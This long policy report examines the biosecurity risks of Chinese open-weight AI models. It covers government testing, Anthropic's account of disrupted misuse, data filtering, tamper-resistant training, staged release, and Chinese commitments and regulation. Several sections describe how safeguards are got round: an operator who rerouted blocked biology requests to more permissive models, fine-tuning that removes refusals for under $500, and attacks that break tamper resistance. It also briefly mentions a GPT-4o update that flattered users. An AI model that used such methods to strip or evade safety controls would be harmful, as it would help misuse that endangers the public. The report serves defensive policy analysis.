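As of early December 2026, NIST's list of the center's news had no assessment of a Chinese model after GLM-5.3, and so none of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash or Kimi K3.1 Pro. The center's reports have included Alibaba's Qwen models only as a comparison for censorship.

CAISI has published no test of whether a Chinese model can troubleshoot a failing virology experiment or design DNA. Public evidence of these models' practical biology skills therefore depends on SecureBio's question sets and on companies such as Reflection that run them. The government may know more than it publishes. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report in November that Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect, and it attached a classified annex.

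The language of a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% when it asked in English. CAISI has not reported its biology results by language, so, like results from BioTIER's English-only prompts, they don't show whether models respond differently to biology questions in Chinese.

No government has published a trial in which people used a Chinese model for biological work. NIST has begun work on methods for this kind of trial, and its draft guide, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

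## What safeguards survive once weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, improve its safeguards, control access to it or withdraw it, as UK AISI notes. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models.

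The loss of monitoring is harder to measure because nobody can count unobserved misuse. The best indication comes from a company that monitors its users.

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases involve research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before.

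The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to work at a military research institute on making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and the developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models.

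In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models confined this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that those two models gave mainly clerical help. In the third, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. The classifiers mostly allowed that work too, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

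Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in these cases intended harm, and the same experiments could help develop vaccines. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence work, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its account. The company also benefits when readers conclude that closed models are safer.

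The report is still good evidence of what monitoring provides. Anthropic relied on a classifier to flag the first request, records to investigate and accounts to ban, and it would have had none of these if the same scientists had run GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Even with these tools, Anthropic had an incomplete view, because some of the traffic went through a service that keeps no record of what users write. In a separate case, about software for attacking air defences, a China-based user ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. Anthropic presumably knew about that model only through the person's use of Claude.

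### Why refusals come off

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. The developer then trains it on far fewer examples that show how to respond to users, including which requests to decline. This training changes whether the model answers a question but barely affects what it learned in pretraining. The Counterfactual describes refusal as a thin layer of behaviour on top of knowledge that stays in the weights.

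Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on new examples, provides evidence that protections added after pretraining leave a model's virology knowledge in place. It is measured in steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after a small batch of text. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have undone even the best of these protections within several hundred steps. That is far too few to teach a model virology from nothing, so the knowledge must already have been there.

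Removing safeguards costs little, even for large models. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that in an independent April 2026 evaluation, researchers spent less than $500 on computing to fine-tune Kimi K2.5 and show how weak its safeguards were. Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article on terrorist misuse, found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models that others had altered this way. It cautions that removing refusals from the very largest models may be unreliable and can make them worse at other things. These problems could slow down an amateur, but Casper and colleagues note that others have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled.

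A hospital that fine-tunes a Chinese model on its own documents may also weaken the model's refusals by accident, and standard tests may not reveal the change. BioTIER scores for open-weight models therefore describe only the version the developer published. Raising GLM's refusal rate to match Beam's would still help prevent misuse by casual users and through hosts that run the model unaltered.

### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

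If later training can't reliably hide knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers came from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute.

They filtered the text in two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of those common in risky biology papers. About 92% of documents passed this stage. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then review the flagged documents and return harmless ones to the collection. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of the more scientific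 text used near the end of training. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

The researchers tested what the models had failed to learn with the WMDP-Biology questions, which Shanghai AI Lab had also used. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and also ran a version without choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without choices. They did about as well as a model trained on unfiltered text on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

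The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of biology text they had removed. The protection withstood as many as 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly disabled one of those later protections, had no effect on the filtered models.

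The barrier is much less impressive when measured in money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filtering would cost less than 100 dollars in computing. The Counterfactual reads the results more favourably, noting that the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one after the full 300 million tokens. The difference matters little in practice because, as O'Brien and colleagues concede, someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra money.

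The scarcity of suitable text may offer some protection once weights are published. The WMDP questions and their accompanying collection of fairly harmless documents cost more than $200,000 to make. Someone who wanted to teach a model truly dangerous biology would need better material and the expertise to select it. People with that expertise need the model's help less, so filtering dangerous biology out of the training data should work best against novices, who worry biosecurity planners most. Nobody has measured how good the text would have to be to teach a model dangerous biology.

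A filtered model can also use text that it never saw in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Agents that search the web can find such text themselves. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this limits the uplift, because a person could run the same search without a model. But a model could still help a novice by explaining a paper they would not understand. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that nobody has tested whether models that know a field also search it better than models that don't.

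Better agents also weaken the protection. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people who would want to undo a filter may currently lack the skill to fine-tune a model. However, agents can now do much of the work of preparing data and running a training job unaided. As they improve, the user's own skill will matter less, and the remaining obstacles will be the cost of computing and the difficulty of finding the right text.

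### Later work on filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents and tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues report that, in this study, filtering reduced knowledge of the unwanted subject more in larger models. This is encouraging because larger models might have been expected to reconstruct the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

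Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They trained models of between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on data without any viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Even for the largest model, fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for 47 to 79 dollars. Protein sequences are available in public databases, so these models lack the protection that scarce data might give a filtered chatbot.

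Recovery did take more effort in larger models in those experiments, so filtering might protect a very large model for longer. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and no one has published a test of filtering near that scale.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering the training text with pushing the model away from the unwanted subject at intervals during pretraining. The experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous biology. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to recover the knowledge as with filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat reduced what the model learned about other subjects, but that trade-off improved as the models grew.

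*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the developer assigns a fixed set of parameters to the dangerous subject during pretraining and deletes them before release. This tolerates labelling mistakes better than data filtering does, because even unlabelled text on the subject mostly changes the assigned parameters. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run can then produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. That would suit a company that wants to publish weights and still sell virology help to verified laboratories.

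*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models that have already finished pretraining. These models, which include DeepSeek's and Moonshot's large models, consist of many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. The method moves hazardous knowledge into added sub-networks that the developer can remove. It combines several techniques, and when any one was left out, the model left after removal still scored between 66% and 70% on the WMDP test. If the full method also worked in the largest models, a Chinese developer could use it without paying for pretraining again.

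### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to change. Some versions simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and reward the model for staying safe despite it. Another technique, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing whenever it deals with a dangerous subject.

Casper and colleagues found that developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside testers have usually broken them within several hundred steps. Developers tend to train and test against a narrow range of attacks, and a different attack then succeeds. The few methods that are more resistant also tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge, far more than O'Brien and colleagues' filtering did.

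Comparisons are difficult because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible evaluation in the field and offers a common test, which it applies to 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. Until developers publish results on a shared test like this, readers can infer little from a claim of tamper resistance about how long a model's safeguards would withstand attack.

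Tamper-resistant training may be more useful as an addition to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking stopped their models from using dangerous text supplied in a prompt, which filtering could not prevent. Combining the two also made the models harder to manipulate with examples. But no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

The team had less success with false information. They used a language model to rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the results into the training text, expecting this to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. The false documents added no clear protection and often raised the models' scores on the biology test, perhaps because even incorrect biology taught the models the usual patterns of such questions.

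### Releasing in stages

A developer can also delay losing control of a model by releasing it in stages. A small group uses the model first, then a wider group through the developer's own service, and the weights come out last or not at all. The developer can watch for misuse at each stage and change its plans. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* argues for tying each step to evidence of safety, so that the most capable models stay closed until their developers can show that the risk is manageable.

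The method does not reduce the model's ability, but its protection ends when the weights are published. A developer can also restrict a release by keeping some of the model's layers on its own servers, or by encrypting the model so that it works only with the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues report that users might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and that constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down. They also report that this kind of encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters; Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

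Developers make the best use of the time before release by finding out what an attacker could do afterwards. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, with access to web browsing. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" danger level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well.

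The first finding is a sound reason to publish, provided that OpenAI's own engineers are at least as good at this as any attacker. The second is a weaker reason, because if every developer compares its model with those already available, each release seems to add little and no one is responsible for the combined effect. Reflection AI used the same reasoning for Beam.

Two Chinese companies have released models roughly in stages. Moonshot waited 11 days before publishing Kimi K3's weights, which gave UK AISI and CAISI time to report on the model's hacking skills, and Z.ai let selected security firms use GLM-5.3 first. Both cases centred on cybersecurity, where a few weeks' warning helps because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that is ready in two weeks, so a delay helps there only if the developer tests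 the model for biological risk and is willing to cancel the release.

### Have Chinese developers used these defences?

No Chinese developer appears to have reported filtering dangerous biology out of its pretraining text, or using any form of tamper-resistant training, for a model it has released. O'Brien and colleagues list four developers that had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content by August 2025, all of them American (Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic). None gave precise details of what it had removed or whether the filtering had worked. A year later, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harmful uses before release.

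Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from parts of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which is the nearest Chinese equivalent to filtering out biology data. The company can therefore filter training data and has been willing to give up some capability for safety, but it has announced nothing similar for biology.

A developer could filter its training data without disclosing it, but test scores make that unlikely. DeepSeek-R1 beat human experts on the WMDP-Biology questions, and GLM-5.2 beat them on SecureBio's virology questions. A model trained without such material should have struggled with both. The companies may still have filtered their data badly. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss, and they suspect success depends on how it is done.

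Computing requirements are a poor explanation for the absence of data filtering, since the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the computation needed. Language may be a larger obstacle. A filter for a Chinese model has to recognise dangerous biology in both Chinese and English, and Casper and colleagues list filtering across languages as an unsolved problem. The commercial objection is probably stronger still, because a developer can relax refusals for a verified hospital or vaccine company, but a model that never learned virology is worse at it for every customer.

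Distillation could also undermine a pretraining filter. Anthropic reports from its own research that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology even when those answers contain little biology. It also says Alibaba was behind more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, mostly to collect Claude's reasoning for training Qwen. Anthropic has an interest in discouraging distillation and has not published the biology results in detail. If the finding holds, a Chinese developer that carefully filtered its pretraining text could restore some of the missing ability by training on a competitor's answers.

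## What Chinese developers have promised and disclosed

Chinese developers have signed three main sets of commitments since 2024. They promised to manage severe risks, test models before release and tell the public about possible dangers. None had promised to remove dangerous biology from its training data, so leaving it in did not break a promise. None of the three sets of commitments mentions biological weapons.

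| Commitments | Chinese signers | Closest wording to biological misuse | What signers agreed to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Z.ai, then MiniMax and others by February 2025 | "Severe risks" | A safety framework, by February 2025 |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.ai | None | Safety measures and potential risks, in general terms |
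| AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, July 2025 | The same 17 and five more | Abuse in "high-risk scenarios" | The same as in December 2024 |

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and their low turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

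The signers agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. MLex (2025) reports that each framework should explain how the company assesses its models and when it would consider a severe risk "intolerable". The UK government stressed that the companies had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. This is the strongest promise any of the Chinese developers has made, because it includes a condition for cancelling a release.

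Each company decides for itself which risks count as severe. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes a separate ministerial statement from the summit that listed helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons as an example of a severe risk. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to the statement, but China did not.

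More companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex noted a significant increase in Chinese signatories, including MiniMax. These new signatories had almost no time to write a framework before the deadline, whereas Z.ai had nearly nine months.

AI Frontiers' 2025 commentary *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Z.ai's nearest equivalent to a framework is the guidance for open-weight models it published with Concordia AI in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline. That guidance is for developers in general, so it is a weaker commitment than a statement of the point at which Z.ai would hold back one of its own GLM models.

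### The Chinese industry commitments

The first 17 signers of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent, Z.ai and ByteDance's cloud business, but not Moonshot. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the alliance.

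The companies committed to appointing a safety team with a named leader, testing models before each release or update, protecting data, securing their infrastructure, being open about risks, and supporting safety research. For large models, they agreed to prioritize testing performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. In those fields a model's mistake could hurt a customer, which is a different risk from biological misuse, where a customer uses correct answers to hurt others.

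One clause applies directly to open weights, but it does not define the "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" that companies should adopt. The companies also set their own "realistic" risk baselines and did not agree to withhold a model that exceeds one. A developer could publish the weights of a model that helps with virology without breaking any of the six commitments, provided it had tested the model and mentioned potential risks in its documentation.

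CAICT and its partners announced a revised version of the AI safety commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, through the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association is a network of research institutions that serves as China's counterpart to the British and American testing bodies. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) gives the full text. Signers now also agree to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields" and prevent it in "high-risk scenarios". A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation. CAICT said it would work with the companies to put the commitments into practice through disclosure and testing.

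The new wording could cover biological weapons, but the companies decide whether it does. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on the conference, notes that the revision does not define frontier risks. On the day of the launch, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The network's founding document, according to AI Frontiers, also called for cooperation against terrorist misuse and for early-warning thresholds for AI that could cause a catastrophe. The officials and academics behind the commitments were therefore already discussing biological weapons when they left them out of the text companies signed.

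The five new signers were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them develops a leading open-weight model. Concordia describes the new companies as joining the original 17, which would include DeepSeek, but AI Frontiers calls DeepSeek conspicuously absent from the second round. DeepSeek may have stayed on the list without taking part in the relaunch.

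CAICT also began collecting examples of how companies carry out the commitments, and its website had summarised 43 by July 2025. Concordia found them generic, with little detail about any one company. Readers cannot tell from them, for example, whether DeepSeek tested R1 for dangerous biological capabilities before publishing its weights.

CAICT and several partners also launched the Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models at the same conference. City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) lists its four principles: safety standards, secure infrastructure, responsible use and international collaboration. These are aims for the open-source community as a whole, and Ant Group is the only AI developer the article names among the backers.

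Experts at the 2026 conference's safety forum on 19 July released five pieces of work, including technical tools, a grading standard and emergency plans, according to 新浪科技's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). The article mentions no new commitments by companies.

### How the Shanghai framework would set a biology threshold

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published at the 2025 conference, is the most specific Chinese proposal for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. It is a guideline for developers of general-purpose models and covers identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing, mitigation and internal governance. Its guiding principle, the "AI-45° Law", is that safety should improve in proportion to ability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph.

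The framework's red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings based on realistic scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. According to Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 assessment, developers identify both by examining where the model will run, who might misuse it, and which of its abilities would help that person.

For biology, the red line might be a deadly pathogen that someone could not have made without the model. A person with little training might make one by asking the model why an experiment keeps failing. A model therefore reaches the yellow line when it makes fewer errors than human experts on the lab's troubleshooting tests. The developer of a closed model could then keep it available while adding classifiers and checking users' identities.

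The framework requires stronger safeguards and controlled deployment for models in the yellow zone, but nobody can control deployment once the weights are public. Under a strict reading, developers could not publish the weights of a yellow-zone model unless its safeguards could persist in the weights themselves. According to the lab's own results, this could have ruled out releasing DeepSeek and Alibaba models that anyone could already download.

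The yellow line for hazardous knowledge has a different weakness. The lab's score counts refusals as well as errors, so a developer can move a model back to the safe side of the line by training it to refuse more, without removing any knowledge. If DeepSeek-R1 had refused every harmful request, its average would have risen from about 40% to about 56%, just past the 55% line. But a user can cheaply remove refusals from a downloaded copy, so the better score would not make that copy any safer.

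No major Chinese developer appears to have announced that it will withhold a model that crosses the yellow lines in Shanghai AI Lab's framework. Z.ai has come closest by helping to write the open-weight guidance. The framework has had more influence on testing. According to AI Frontiers, the lab's methods and choice of risks now resemble those of British and American evaluators.

### What developers have published

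SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. It found model-specific results for 31 models (3.6%), and the companies had published those results by launch for only nine models (1.1%) (summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026)).

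SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals and dangerous abilities. For 16 models, the results came out after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. SemiAnalysis found no results for 93% of reasoning models, the type improving fastest.

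Seven of the nine companies, all except Moonshot and StepFun, had signed the December 2024 commitments. The low figure does not prove that the seven broke their commitments, because they promised to test models before release but not to publish the results, and the count includes models from before anyone had signed. It does show that, in most of these cases, outsiders could not tell a company that tested every model thoroughly from one that tested none.

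The percentage also makes the record look worse than it would if only leading models were counted. The nine companies released about 150 models a year, and many of these must have been small variants or specialised systems that few people would expect to have a full safety report. Counting each company's best model from each year would be a fairer test of its practice.

SemiAnalysis's 3.6% figure covers only Chinese companies, so it does not show how far they lag behind American ones. American developers usually, but not always, publish a system card with their leading models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one because it did not consider the model a frontier model, and Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available. An American count that included every minor release would also fall well short of 100%, though probably not as low as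 3.6%.

Chinese developers publish even less about biology. SecurityLab reports that only three documents in the SemiAnalysis review included tests of cyberattack or biological abilities, and that GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of them. Technical reports for DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models have therefore hardly ever included tests of dangerous biological skill. Even GLM-5.3 may not be much of an exception, because Z.ai delayed releasing its weights over hacking concerns. So outsiders have to rely on tests by SecureBio, Reflection AI and the US government.

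Unpublished tests exist. CAICT evaluated 15 models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, which leaves two that it presumably rated higher. CAICT's tests had identified high risks, but it anonymised most of the reported results. CAICT, which organises the companies' commitments, therefore knows more about their models than the public does.

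The companies probably run private tests. Z.ai judged GLM-5.3's hacking skills serious enough to delay releasing the weights, which it could hardly have done without measuring them. Moonshot must also have had some reason to remove cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Neither company has announced a similar decision about biology, so there is less reason to assume they test for it as carefully.

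### DeepSeek and Tencent invite outside testers

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro, a real change for a company that had published very little about safety. DeepSeek gave up any say over the findings, and Concordia AI published unfavourable ones, including results for the unprotected version that people get when they download the weights.

The timing made the assessment much less useful as a safeguard. Concordia published it on 26 November, 105 days after DeepSeek released the weights. By then DeepSeek's own service had been sending V4 Pro requests to a newer model for more than two months. The results could help hosts and companies that still run V4 Pro, but they came too late to influence the decision to release the weights. An assessment published before DeepSeek releases the weights of its next large model would be much stronger evidence of a new policy.

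Chinese developers also depend on a small group of evaluators. Concordia helped write the Shanghai framework and runs a platform that monitors risks in leading models. It assessed DeepSeek in the same month that it published guidance with Z.ai, a competitor whose GLM-5.3 was a comparison model in that assessment. This overlap does not suggest that Concordia favoured either company, but developers and readers would benefit from other independent testers to compare with Concordia.

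Tencent has moved closer to American practice. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the company's new Hy4 model came with an 81-page system card that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. A system card is better than a separately commissioned evaluation because the developer publishes it as part of the release. Tencent had also said it would pay particular attention to biological and cyber risks, so Hy4 is probably the best example so far of a Chinese developer including biology in its own safety reporting.

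Thorbecke sees these steps as part of a wider shift that includes Moonshot's cut to K3.1 Pro's cyber skills, Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's new guardrails for its latest flagship, but she doubts it will be enough. Moonshot and Z.ai acted over cybersecurity, so the shift is narrower for biology. Alibaba's decision to keep its most powerful version closed does more to limit biological misuse, even if the motive was commercial, because the company can still monitor and block that model's users.

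### Why the gap is so wide

Some Chinese officials and companies may doubt that the danger is real. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", while state media called them a "Cold War playbook". Both objected to a slowdown because they thought it would protect America's lead, and a company could share that objection and still test its models for dangerous biological capabilities.

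jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, offers a related impression from following Chinese companies, that they expect AI to match human abilities but not to surpass them vastly. That might explain a lack of concern about machines escaping control. It is a poor explanation for ignoring pathogens, because GLM-5.2 has already outscored virologists on a troubleshooting test and nobody needs a superintelligent model to misuse it. Yu's warning in 2025 also shows that some influential people in China take the weapons risk seriously. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has called for international cooperation on AI that improves itself, according to Thorbecke.

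Competition is another likely cause. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who felt he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same models anyway. Liu was writing about AI replacing his own work, so the post is evidence of pressure inside DeepSeek but not of a decision to skip safety tests. American companies face similar pressure but publish more.

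Chinese companies have an extra reason to keep bad results private. The US government tests their models as products of an "adversary", and publishing proof that a model is skilled with viruses might give American officials grounds to restrict it. No developer has cited this concern, but it would help explain why published biology results are so rare.

Liu also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply. Z.ai made a similar case at the 2026 World AI Conference, saying that true security comes from openness rather than isolation (Yicai Global, *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China’s AI Sector*, 2026). This belief is a reason to publish weights, but it doesn't justify withholding safety results, which a commitment to openness should make easier to share.

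The evidence that companies lack safety staff is indirect. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers produced 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and that the research groups are concentrated in universities. This pattern is consistent with small safety teams inside the companies, but it does not measure their size. Staff shortages might explain thin reporting at DeepSeek or Moonshot, but that explanation is hard to believe for Alibaba or ByteDance. Testing refusals also takes fairly few resources. Reflection, a start-up, ran SecureBio's 542 prompts on 13 models, including its competitors'.

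The best-supported explanation is that neither the law nor the commitments developers have signed require the tests. SecurityLab, summarising SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese rules mainly cover applications, content and the behaviour of AI agents, and do not require developers to test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. Companies that already employ people to check answers for banned content could add biology questions at modest cost.

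## What Chinese regulators require before a model is released

Chinese AI companies check answers for banned content because the law holds them responsible for what their chatbots produce. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other central government bodies. Since 15 August 2023, the Measures have applied to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China through a website, an app or a programming interface. A company or university that builds a model without offering it to the mainland public is exempt.

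### From training data to filing

Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The wording is vague, but a chatbot that millions of people can ask about the news almost certainly qualifies. According to the Library of Congress (2023), an earlier draft would have required every provider to apply for an assessment before offering a service to the public.

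The Measures don't explain what the assessment involves. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, provided the details in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation (2025) then issued a national standard with the same title, in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud business helped to draft it. The standard is formally only recommended, but its drafters meant it to support filing and testing, so a company that ignores it risks trouble with the regulator.

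Taken together, the two documents and the Measures lead a developer through these steps:

1. Sample each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards, and drop any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Filter the rest with keywords, classifiers and spot checks by people.
2. Train the model to give safe answers, and inspect it for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour).
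3. Build a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords and three banks of test questions, in every language the service supports.
4. Test the data and the model against fixed pass marks, or pay an outside assessor to do it.
5. Submit the assessment report with the filing.
6. After launch, screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter banned content, refresh the questions every month and repeat the assessment after any important update.

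| What the assessor tests | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | – | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
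| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Like BioTIER, the last two rows measure both refusal and over-refusal. The standard defines a model's output as its original text, before any other processing, so a developer can't reach the 90% mark just by adding an external filter. It has to train the required behaviour into the model, and if the company publishes the weights, they include that training.

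The pass marks are less strict than they look because each developer writes its own questions and may run its own tests. The standard's English translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

### Political content, social content and weapons

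An appendix to the standard lists the 31 risks that the questions must cover. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* notes that regulators around the world recognise some of these risks, including biased algorithms and leaked personal data.

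The list does not mention weapons, pathogens or toxins. The closest entries are promoting terrorism, endangering national security, endangering another person's health, and a general entry for content that other laws prohibit. An explicit request for help with a biological attack would probably fall under one of these, but a question about why a virus culture keeps failing would not.

The quotas allow questions on biology but don't require them. The must-refuse bank needs at least 20 questions on each of the 17 political, social and discrimination risks, which accounts for 340 of the 500. A developer could use the other 160 for dangerous biology. The must-answer bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

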